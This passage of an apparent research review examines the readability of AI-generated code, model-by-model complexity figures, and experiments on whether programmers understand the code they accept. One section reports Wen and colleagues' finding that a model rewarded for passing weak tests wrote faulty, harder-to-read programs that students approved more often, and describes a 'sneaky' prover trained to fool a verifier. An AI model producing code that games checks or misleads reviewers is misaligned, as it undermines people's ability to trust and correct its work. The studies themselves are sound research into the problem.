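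They also compared the older models with programmers' votes on 119 Java snippets from JetBrains, which makes programming tools, and found no correlation higher than 0.34. The snippets appear to be those from *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, which would make this the most direct test of such models on generated code. That paper does report, however, that both the programmers and the models often rated generated code as readable when it was concise and would run.

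Ye and colleagues did not measure how well people understood the code. They also could not check correctness on World of Code, so a generated function there might have scored well because it left out something the human version handled.

The study doesn't cover larger pieces of software. The researchers rewrote each World of Code request so that it made sense without the rest of the project, which removed much of what a reviewer has to think about, such as whether a generated function repeats one the project already has or depends on a setting in another file. Ye and colleagues looked for high coupling, where parts of a program rely too heavily on each other, and found none in either group. They attribute this to the size of the samples, since coupling usually shows up across files. A pull request with forty readable functions can still be hard to follow if the reader can't tell how they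 fit together.

### Shorter code with more vulnerabilities

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, made a much larger comparison with older models. They started with 285,249 Python and 221,795 Java functions from public GitHub projects. They took ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) versions of these functions from an existing data set and generated others with DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. All the models worked from the descriptions attached to the human-written functions. The last column of the table gives the share of functions in which a static analysis tool reported at least one security vulnerability.

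| Language | Author | Average lines | Average cyclomatic complexity | Functions with a reported vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | People | 12.7 | 3.97 | 5.6% |
| Python | ChatGPT | 6.9 | 2.47 | 8.0% |
| Python | DeepSeek-Coder | 5.2 | 2.00 | 8.0% |
| Python | Qwen2.5-Coder | 4.5 | 1.84 | 5.7% |
| Java | People | 13.4 | 3.48 | 3.0% |
| Java | ChatGPT | 8.4 | 2.35 | 8.2% |
| Java | DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7 | 1.83 | 19.6% |
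| Java | Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.1 | 1.90 | 6.1% |

The generated functions were about half as long as the human ones and had fewer branches. They were also more repetitive, with a smaller vocabulary across the whole collection. That should make them quicker to read, but Cotroneo and colleagues, who did not run any of the code, caution that short code may handle fewer errors and unusual inputs. The most common problem flagged in the Python code from all three models was an unused function argument, which occurred 213,264 times in Qwen's output. This can mislead readers into assuming that the argument affects the result. It may also sometimes mean that the model left out part of the task.

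Very readable code can contain a vulnerability. Suppose a function unpacks a customer's upload with `os.system("unzip " + filename)`, which passes a command to the operating system. The line's purpose is clear, but if the file's name contains a semicolon followed by another command, the server may run that command too. In Python, the tool reported this flaw, called command injection, 13,419 times in ChatGPT's code and 2,243 times in human-written code.

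These counts are warnings from a pattern-matching tool, not confirmed attacks, and all three models are now old. Poor checks for unusual conditions accounted for 13,157 warnings in the human Python code, compared with 1,539 in ChatGPT's. Still, DeepSeek-Coder's Java was the least branched and by far the most vulnerable, which is a good reason not to treat low complexity as a sign of safety.

### Company files and agents' clean-ups

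*Code Readability in the Age of Large Language Models* (Takerngsaksiri, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2025) used 144 tasks that engineers at the software company Atlassian had already completed. HULA, an agent running on GPT-4, attempted the same tasks, and the researchers compared its code with the engineers' code across 250 files in six languages. HULA normally works with an engineer who corrects its plan and code, but the researchers turned this feedback off.

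Cyclomatic complexity was practically the same on both sides. The generated files were somewhat longer: the chance that a randomly chosen generated file was longer than a human one exceeded the chance of the reverse by 23 percentage points. The generated files also did slightly worse on the maintainability index, a composite score for how easy code should be to maintain:

$$\text{MI} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{100}{171}\left(171 - 5.2\ln V - 0.23\,C - 16.2\ln L\right)\right)$$

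Here $L$ is the number of lines, $C$ is the cyclomatic complexity and $V$ measures size by counting the operators, names and values in the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude that generated and human code are comparably readable. The differences they found are small, but they measured size and complexity and did not ask anyone to rate the files. Atlassian also has a commercial interest in the answer. Its post about the study, *Why Code Readability Still Matters in the Age of LLM Agents* (2025), introduces the subject through the company's own coding agents.

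An agent can also try to improve existing code. Horikawa et al. (2026), in *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, searched nearly 1.4 million commits by five coding agents for messages with words such as "readability" and "clarity", and found only 4,115 (0.3%). They then measured the code before and after 403 of these commits, all in Python projects. The number of lines grew in 71.5% of the commits, and the maintainability index dropped in 56.1%. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7% and fell in 9.7%.

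This looks bad for the agents, especially since simplifying complicated logic was their most common aim. It was a goal of 42.4% of the commits that the researchers classified by hand, compared with 18.2% in an earlier study of human readability changes. But the measures penalise some real improvements. In the formula above, doubling the number of lines while everything else stays the same costs

$$\frac{100}{171} \times 16.2 \times \ln 2 \approx 6.6 \text{ points}$$

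so splitting a dense expression into several named steps can lower the index even if it helps the reader. The typical drop was also tiny, with a median of 0.12 points. Some commits probably mixed a readability change with new features, which would add lines and branches for other reasons, as Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge. They did not run the same before-and-after measurements on human commits, so the results do not show that people do any better.

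### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compare generated code with different baselines. An upvoted puzzle solution sets a higher standard than an ordinary function from a public project. Atlassian's engineers had written their files for real tasks in a codebase they worked on, while the study by Horikawa and colleagues compared the agents' code only with the previous version of the same code.

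The task also affects how much code a model writes. Cotroneo's models received a short description and a function to fill in, and usually wrote less code than the human author, who may have added checks for situations not in the description. HULA worked with a whole repository, revised its code until it passed automatic checks, and wrote slightly more than the engineers.

Results vary by programming language even within one study. Atlassian's generated files were about as long as human ones in Java, Kotlin, Go and Scala, but longer in Python and TypeScript. In Cotroneo's data, Qwen produced the most static analysis warnings of any author in Python and the fewest in Java, apart from security warnings. Ye and Horikawa studied only Python, so their results may not apply to teams that write Java.

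The choice of measure can reverse the result. The long version of the late-fee function would score worse than the short one on line count and cyclomatic complexity, yet many beginners would find it easier to follow. Averages also hide differences between functions. Cotroneo found generated code simpler on average, while Ye found excessive complexity to be its most common problem. Both findings can be true because Ye labelled only the generated functions that had done worse than a human version. The two studies also used models about two generations apart, which may explain some of the difference.

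Programmers also disagree. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues surveyed 118 practitioners in June 2024, and 39% said that generated code was more readable than human code, 27% said the opposite, and 34% saw no difference. Some found human solutions easier to understand but found the nested loops and conditions in them harder to read.

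## Does code become easier or harder to read as models improve?

Nobody has established that code becomes steadily easier or harder to read as models improve. Some new releases have written 40% less code than their predecessors for the same tasks, and others have written more than twice as much. Line for line, the code has become more tangled in some releases and less tangled in others. Most of the figures come from one company that sells code-checking tools and measures code with software instead of asking people to read it. In an independent test of longer projects, newer models from one developer wrote tidier code, but newer models from two others did not.

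### One company's Java tests

Since 2025, Sonar (formerly SonarSource), the company that introduced cognitive complexity, has given new models the same set of about 4,440 Java tasks and run its static analysis tool, SonarQube, on the code they write. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025) reported on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

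Sonar says it gives each model one attempt at each task. About 550 of the tasks come from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short problems with tests, and the pass rate covers only those. The other 3,900 or so come from ComplexCodeEval, a collection based on public software projects, and have no tests that Sonar can run, so for about 88% of the tasks Sonar measures the length and complexity of code without knowing whether it works.

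Sonar has a commercial reason to find that generated code needs checking. Plushcap's *August 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of company blogs, lists nine posts that Sonar published that month. Two evaluate new models, and six promote or explain Sonar's own tools.

Sonar also revises its figures. *The intelligence paradox* (Prasenjit Sarkar, 2026) reported a pass rate of 82.38% for Claude Opus 4.6. Sonar later changed this to 82.55%, and then to 82.72% in the edition that Sonar (2026) used to evaluate Opus 5. It also raised Opus 4.7 from 82.52% to 83.66%, which put that model almost a point ahead of Opus 4.6 instead of level with it. One point is only five or six of the tested tasks, so gaps of that size mean little. The changes in code length are far too large for such revisions to explain.

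In an early test by Sonar, GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting (GPT-5-minimal) wrote more complex code than the older Claude Sonnet 4 but passed fewer of the tests. It wrote 490,010 lines, over 30% more than Claude Sonnet 4. Its code was also no cleaner than that of its predecessor, GPT-4o, which was over a year older. Sonar's *How to choose your LLM without ruining your Java code* reports 26.65 problems per 1,000 lines for GPT-5-minimal and 26.08 for GPT-4o.

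Prasenjit Sarkar, in *New data on code quality*, nevertheless described a general pattern: as models pass more tests, their code gets longer and more complex. He works in marketing at Sonar and is not the Sarkar whose research on programming with AI appeared earlier. His own figures fit the pattern poorly:

| Model | Pass rate | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 Thinking | 83.62% | 639,465 |
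| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.72% | Less than half of Opus 4.5's |
| GPT-5.2 High | 80.66% | 974,379 |

The model with the lowest pass rate of the three wrote the most code. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the best pass rate with short code of low cognitive complexity, but its code also had the most reported problems per line among the recent models in that round.

Different reasoning settings also complicate the comparison. GPT-5.2 High wrote about twice as much code as GPT-5-minimal, but "High" and "minimal" refer to how much reasoning a model does before it answers. When Sonar ran GPT-5 at four reasoning levels, the model wrote substantially more code at higher levels. Some of the doubling may therefore come from the setting rather than the change of model, and the two totals alone are not enough to tell how much.

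### Density and volume

The Claude Opus models make a better comparison, because Sonar ran each in a thinking mode. On the same tasks, Opus 4.6 wrote 566,389 lines and Opus 4.7 wrote 336,283, 40% fewer, with nearly the same pass rate. But the shorter code was denser, as Prasenjit Sarkar points out in *Claude Opus 4.7*. Cognitive complexity rose from 132.1 to 171.22 points per 1,000 lines, and comments dropped from 8.2% to 3.8%. He concludes that each line takes more effort to review, even though there are fewer lines.

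Whether that makes the code harder to read depends on how much of it there is. A reviewer who has to check a finished task cares about the total, which is the density multiplied by the length:

$$\text{complexity per task} = \frac{\text{lines per task} \times \text{complexity per 1,000 lines}}{1{,}000}$$

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the code became more complex per line but less complex per task. Opus 4.6 wrote 127.4 lines per task at 132.1 complexity points per 1,000 lines, or about 16.8 points per task. Opus 4.7 wrote 75.7 lines per task at 171.22 points per 1,000 lines, or about 13.0 points per task.

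The step from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, went the other way. Sonar counted 391,456 lines from Opus 4.8 and 916,813 from Opus 5, over 4,441 tasks. Complexity per 1,000 lines fell from 146.40 to 132.29. Per task, this comes to

$$\text{Opus 4.8:}\quad \frac{391{,}456}{4{,}441} \approx 88 \text{ lines}, \qquad \frac{88.1 \times 146.40}{1{,}000} \approx 12.9 \text{ points}$$

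$$\text{Opus 5:}\quad \frac{916{,}813}{4{,}441} \approx 206 \text{ lines}, \qquad \frac{206.4 \times 132.29}{1{,}000} \approx 27.3 \text{ points}$$

The average line became about 10% less complex, while the average task became more than twice as complex, so whether the code became simpler depends on whether complexity is measured per line or per task.

The same calculation works for three OpenAI models. Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra* compares two versions of GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5, all at medium reasoning effort.

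| Model | Lines per task | Cognitive complexity per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per task | Comments | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 127 | 132.1 | 16.8 | 8.2% | 82.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 76 | 171.2 | 13.0 | 3.8% | 83.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 88 | 146.4 | 12.9 | 6.9% | 82.9% |
| Opus 5 | 206 | 132.3 | 27.3 | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158 | 151.3 | 23.9 | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 169 | 143.2 | 24.2 | 1.5% | 82.0% |
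| GPT-5.6 Terra | 139 | 161.5 | 22.4 | 0.9% | 80.0% |

Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 write code with almost the same complexity per line, but Opus 5's code has about 60% more total complexity per task. Among each company's models, the ones that wrote more code generally had less complexity per line. Low complexity per line may therefore mean only that a model spread similar logic over more lines.

The size and complexity measurements for GPT-5.5 were stable across two reports. *OpenAI GPT-5.5*, by Prasenjit Sarkar, originally reported 703,324 lines and a cognitive complexity of 151.8, based on ten runs. The later comparison with GPT-5.6 gives 702,720 lines and a complexity of 151.27. Security vulnerabilities per million lines changed more, from 75 to 68.

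### What the extra code contains

Opus 5 split its code into many more functions. Sonar counted 122,650, up from 48,734, or about 28 per task instead of 11. The average function shrank slightly, from 8.0 lines to 7.5.

Splitting code this way affects the two complexity scores differently. The function that counts overdue library loans had three nested conditions, a cognitive complexity of 6 and a cyclomatic complexity of 4. Here is the same logic in two functions:

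```python
def is_overdue(loan, today):
    return not loan.returned and loan.due < today   # cyclomatic +1, cognitive +1

def count_overdue(loans, today):
    overdue = 0
    for loan in loans:                   # cyclomatic +1, cognitive +1
        if is_overdue(loan, today):      # cyclomatic +1, cognitive +2
            overdue += 1
    return overdue
```

Total cognitive complexity drops to 4 because there is less nesting, while total cyclomatic complexity rises to 5 because every function starts at 1. Many people would find this version easier to read, since the name `is_overdue` explains the test. But they have to look in two places to see the whole rule, and neither score counts this. With 28 functions per task, a reader may spend more time following calls than working out branches.

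This may explain an odd result in Sonar's figures. Cyclomatic complexity per 1,000 lines rose by 4% from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, while cognitive complexity fell by 10%. If each function contributes one point, subtracting the number of functions leaves the number of decision points:

$$\text{Opus 4.8:}\quad 228.40 - 124.5 = 103.9 \qquad\qquad \text{Opus 5:}\quad 237.82 - 133.8 = 104.0$$

So the two models' code branched equally often, and the rise came from the extra functions. Cognitive complexity probably fell because the nesting was shallower.

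The same subtraction weakens one claim about GPT-5.6 Sol. Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar call its code easier to read than GPT-5.5's, partly because cyclomatic complexity dropped from 250.57 to 220.45 per 1,000 lines. But Sol wrote fewer, longer functions, averaging 9.1 lines instead of 7.6, which accounts for about 22 of the 30 points. Decision points fell only from about 119 to 111 per 1,000 lines.

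Comments also add to the length of Opus 5's code. Sonar says its line counts include comments, but the percentages it gives for Opus 5 are correct only if the counts exclude them. With comments added, the code runs to about 231 lines per task instead of 95. Some of those comments may save the reader time, especially in unfamiliar code. Others may only repeat the line below, a pattern Ye and colleagues found in generated code. Sonar doesn't assess the quality of the comments it counts, though its warnings per line about naming, style and documentation rose by 73%.

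Nobody has shown what all the extra code was for. On the 544 tasks with tests, Opus 5 solved about 482 and Opus 4.8 about 451. Some of the extra code may be checks that helped Opus 5 solve about 31 more tasks. But most of the code came from tasks without tests, where Sonar could not tell a useful check from an unrequested feature.

Sonar acknowledges that comparing densities makes a wordy model look better than it should if the extra code was unnecessary, and that a team relying on density alone would badly underestimate its review work. SonarQube reported 18,814 problems in Opus 5's code (4.2 per task) and 6,945 in Opus 4.8's (1.6 per task). About 96% of these were code smells.

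Some of the faults that became more common are also hard to see by reading. Concurrency problems, such as a counter that loses an addition when two tasks overlap, can occur in tidy code as easily as in messy code. They nearly doubled from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, from 105 to 205 per million lines, and more than doubled from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, from 165 to 352. Opus 5's control-flow mistakes per line, however, fell by half.

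### Projects that grow

Each of Sonar's tasks ends after one answer. In real projects, people and agents keep adding to the same code, and an awkward early decision can make every later change harder to follow. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, an agent received a new requirement and had to extend its own earlier code. It did not get the previous conversation, so it had to figure out how the program worked from the files.

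In one problem, agents build a tool that searches source code. The first stage covers only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on code structure, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python's rules into the whole program at the start will have to rewrite much of it later. The instructions describe only what the finished tool should do, and the agents never see the tests.

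Orlanski and colleagues used two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To compute it, they first give each function a "mass":

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

Here CC is cyclomatic complexity. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

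Suppose a program has one large function with a CC of 12 and 64 lines, for a mass of 12 × 8 = 96. It also has six small functions, each with a CC of 4 and 16 lines, for a combined mass of 6 × 4 × 4 = 96. Its erosion is 96/192 = 0.50. An agent needs to add three branches and 36 lines. If it puts them in the large function, that function's mass grows to 15 × 10 = 150, and erosion rises to 150/246 = 0.61. If it writes a new function instead, with a mass of 4 × 6 = 24, erosion falls to 96/216 = 0.44.

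The agents usually made their programs worse. Erosion rose in 77% of the projects and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 went from 3.6 to 23.7. In one project, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, which one helper function could have replaced.

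Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 public Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, while verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44. Erosion rose in 53% of the public projects, and by much less at each step than in the agents' code. These speeds are only roughly comparable because the researchers sampled up to 30 commits at random from each public project, so a step there could cover anything from a small edit to a long stretch of development, while each stage in the agents' test added a set of new requirements. The agents were also prompted only to produce a solution.

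A prompt to avoid wasteful code lowered GPT-5.5's erosion score from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the public projects, and its verbosity score from 0.32 to 0.21. But the share of stages in which the model passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models tested, such prompts mostly made the code cleaner at the start and did little to slow its decline from one stage to the next.

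The results for successive models, all with the plain prompt, bear most directly on whether better models write more readable code:

| Model | Stages with every test passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
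| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.6% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 0.76 | 0.51 |

OpenAI's models improved on both measures of quality while passing more stages. Anthropic's models got slightly worse, although the changes are small compared with the variation within each model's results. Moonshot AI's Kimi more than doubled the number of stages it passed, but its code became a little more eroded and verbose.

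### No common direction

Both sets of tests show that models do not all move the same way, but their results for particular models differ. By Sonar's figures, GPT-5.5's code for a task contains nearly twice as much complexity as Opus 4.7's. In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 has the cleanest code of all and Opus 4.7 some of the least clean. Sonar used short Java tasks, and the calculation above adds up all the complexity. SlopCodeBench used growing Python projects and measured how much of the complexity was concentrated in a few functions. A model that writes a lot of well-organised code can therefore do worse on the first measure, and better on the second, than a model that writes a little code in one enormous function.

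Among Sonar's seven models, pass rate has almost no correlation with complexity per task (Spearman correlation of about −0.11). Opus 5 has both the highest pass rate and the highest complexity, but Opus 4.8 combines a fairly high pass rate with the lowest complexity, and GPT-5.5 combines a fairly low pass rate with high complexity. Seven models from two companies are too few to rule out a trend, and Sonar's pass rate covers only short problems that recent models mostly solve.

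Even the doubling in Opus 5's output may not carry over to other work. In Sonar's tests, it generated 3.6 times as many tokens as Opus 4.8. But Snorkel AI (2026), a company that helped fund SlopCodeBench, reports that Opus 5 generated substantially fewer tokens on average than Opus 4.8 on Senior SWE-bench, a set of realistic software engineering tasks for agents. This casts doubt on a general rule that newer models are wordier, but it doesn't prove that Opus 5's changes were shorter, because an agent's tokens can include reasoning and commands as well as code.

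These figures also don't measure how people read the code. Cognitive complexity tracks reading time much better than it tracks correct answers, so the doubling per task suggests that Opus 5's code would take longer to read but is weak evidence that people would understand it less well.

### What training rewards

One possible reason for the lack of a trend is that a common way of training models to program doesn't reward readability. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the score can depend only on whether the code passes its tests. The two versions of the late-fee function, one with needless comments and one squeezed into a single line, would then get the same reward.

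If training rewards a model only for passing tests, the readability of its code can change only as a side effect, plausibly in either direction. Breaking a long problem into small named functions might help the model avoid mistakes, and would also help human readers. Extra checks for unusual inputs may help a program pass more tests, but they make it longer. And if a tangle of special cases passes the tests, the reward does not favor replacing it with something simpler.

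AI developers also train models on human judgments, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People might reward clear code, which would teach models to write it. But they might also reward code that only looks correct, especially if they have little time to check.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested that danger in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by training a small model, based on DeepSeek-Coder-7B, on competition-style programming problems. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train with, so they first observed how people checked programs. People mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest of a problem's tests, out of an average of 34.

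Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written before and after this training, for a sample of 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version of the model had written each program.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
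| Faulty programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Training the model raised the students' approval of its programs by 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The middle row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, and there the detection rate, the share of faulty programs that the students caught, fell from about 70% to 52%. The students spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

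The faulty programs written after training were also harder to read than those written before it, with fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. In one example, the earlier program put its logic in a separate function called `check`, where a reader could easily find the mistake. The later one used nested loops and conditions with no helper function. The students resorted to testing it, and it passed every test they wrote. But it passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

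The experiment can't show how many of the extra errors came from poor readability, because the programs changed in two ways at once. They were harder to follow, and training had also prepared them to pass the kind of simple test that students write. Nine of the ten students made more errors with the programs produced after training, but with so few people the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

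For programming, the title also overstates the role of human feedback. The reward was based on two easy tests, meant to imitate hurried human checking. When Wen and colleagues used the full sets of tests instead, the model wrote correct code more often and its mistakes misled people far less. This supports the narrower conclusion that weak tests can train a model to write wrong code that people accept. The model was tiny by current standards, so we can infer little about newer models from the size of the effect.

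### Training for answers people can check

Training can also directly reward output that is easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a method, developed at OpenAI and applied to written solutions to school maths problems. The work began with the concern that training only for correct answers can make solutions harder to follow.

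Researchers used a large model, the prover, to write solutions and a smaller one, the verifier, to judge whether they were correct. The prover was rewarded in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong ones that the verifier accepted. The researchers then trained the verifier on these solutions and repeated the process. Without the sneaky solutions, the verifier might learn to treat confident wording or a neat layout as a sign of correctness. Because the verifier is small, the helpful prover has to write solutions that a less capable model can follow.

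Over successive rounds of training, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful prover's work, even though the training had used a small model as the reader, but less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The same process can therefore produce either work that is easier to check or more convincing mistakes, depending on which role it rewards.

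The human result makes this more relevant to readability than any of Sonar's scores. But a maths solution has all its steps on the page, while a program may depend on libraries, settings and timing that neither a small model nor a person can see in the text. Training a verifier for code would also require tests that can tell correct programs from wrong ones. With only the two easiest tests for each problem, the verifier would learn to accept the same faulty programs that Wen's students accepted.

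## Do programmers understand the code they accept?

Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that programming is mainly about building a theory in the programmers' minds, and that producing the program comes second. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, to mean knowledge that lets people do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a library's lending system knows why late fees start after three days, and where a new rule for students would fit. The code and its documentation record only part of this knowledge.

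Naur's best-known example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Group A had written it, and group B wanted to extend it. Group B's members were highly motivated and had the full program text and plenty of documentation. In several major cases they still proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure, although the documentation discussed at length the facilities they needed. Members of group A spotted these cases instantly and could suggest simple solutions that fitted the existing design.

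For Naur, a program is alive as long as the team that has its theory controls changes to it. It dies when that team breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. People notice this when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team can revive the program only by rebuilding the theory. By this standard, a program that an agent wrote and nobody studied may never have been alive.

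Programmers who wrote code by hand had to understand it to some extent. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, calls this a control gate, because a programmer who doesn't understand unfamiliar code will probably fail to change it. This gate is absent when someone reviews a generated change that has already passed its tests, so they can accept the change while wrongly believing they understand it.

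Reviewers therefore have to judge their own understanding, and Spinellis cites psychological research suggesting that people do this badly. In one study, students greatly overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices such as can openers and photocopiers. Spinellis expects junior programmers to be most at risk, because judging an answer takes much the same skill as producing one.

Having to write code by hand never guaranteed that programmers understood it, since they could always copy an answer from the web or change lines until the tests passed. Spinellis also reasons from general psychology and reports no measurements of programmers, though several recent experiments provide some.

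### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial through a research programme at Anthropic. The 52 participants used Python at least once a week, and more than half had been coding for seven years or longer, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, including a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

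The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 15 percentage points (p = 0.010). Anthropic's post about the trial reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, although its chart shows about 65% without AI, which fits the 4.15-point difference better. The AI group was not significantly faster, but all 26 of its members finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 who worked without AI.

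The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three instead of one, and had to fix them alone. Many of these errors came from misusing Trio, such as by calling a function that runs in the background and never waiting for it to finish. Fixing them taught people how the library worked.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

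| Style of use | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
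| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The best quiz scores came from two people who let the AI write the code and then asked it questions about the result. Typing out the generated code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so slowing down was apparently not enough to improve understanding.

These groups are very small, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that participants chose how to use AI. People who were curious about Trio may have both asked more questions and remembered more. The same paper describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, that found the opposite overall result. Access to an assistant raised scores in later testing without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly for people who had used it to explain concepts.

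The participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial also had little reason to learn Trio. They received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as they could, and most would probably never use the library again. A coding agent would have required even less effort from them than a chat assistant, so Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further. But the quiz tested knowledge of the library, and a person who knows little about Trio can still understand the twenty lines they handed in. Also, about a third of the AI users never asked for generated code.

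### Changing an existing program

*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) studied a more common job, adding features to a program someone else wrote. Fifteen graduate students worked on about 3,800 lines of a sports web application. Each had 30 minutes to add one feature without AI and another 30 to add a similar one with GitHub Copilot. After each feature, they answered questions about the existing code, such as which function to check for a given bug or what removing a certain block would do.

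| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the first part of the feature | 1,282 seconds | 632 seconds |
| Tests passed, out of 13 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Comprehension score | 52% | 48% |

The difference in comprehension was not statistically significant, and with only 15 people the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Ten of the 15 said Copilot had not helped them understand the application. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but scored only 5 out of 15 for comprehension.

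All the students worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they started the second feature. Qiao and colleagues note that this familiarity should have raised their comprehension scores, but the scores did not rise. It would also have made the students faster and more successful, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in speed and test results came from Copilot. An earlier experiment with ten undergraduates, *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), also found that students worked faster with Copilot, but they worried that they did not know how or why its suggestions worked.

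Among students using Copilot, the eight who understood the code best switched from writing code back to looking at it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. Those seven also spent more of the session reading Copilot's responses, 24% compared with 8%. Checking code more often may have improved students' understanding, or stronger programmers may check more often.

Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code*, found less cause for concern. They gave ten advanced students, all with some industry experience, less than three hours to repair user registration in a 35,000-line program. Three of the five students with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Both groups showed all 25 kinds of problem-solving behaviour that the researchers had listed, such as forming a hypothesis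 about the code. The students with ChatGPT gave it parts of the work but kept reasoning about the program. Ten people are too few to say much about how well each group understood the result.

### Explaining their own code

Other experiments asked people about the code they had just handed in. *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, an issue of the engineering managers' newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, summarises one with 69 participants. Each did one task with AI and one without, then answered technical questions about their code with no AI or internet access. The researchers used "code ownership" to mean the share of correct answers, not a feeling of ownership.

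People completed far more of the task with AI (a median score of 84 out of 100, instead of 35), but the median share of questions they answered correctly fell from 100% to 87.5%. The estimated odds ratio for a correct answer was 0.58. At that ratio, someone who would have answered 90% of the questions correctly without AI (odds of 9 to 1) would answer about 84% correctly with it (odds of about 5.2 to 1), a drop of only six percentage points.

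The loss was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why the person had implemented something in a particular way. It was large on the task where AI helped most, writing a set of tests from scratch. With AI, median completeness on that task rose from 42.5 to 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 67%. Some of this drop may be because people who completed less of the test suite had less code to explain.

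People also finished sooner with AI, in a median of 43 minutes instead of 63, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for people being quicker on the second of their two tasks. This adds to the doubt about the speed gain in the Copilot study, where the AI task always came second.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half of the experiment used a coding agent that edited the students' files directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

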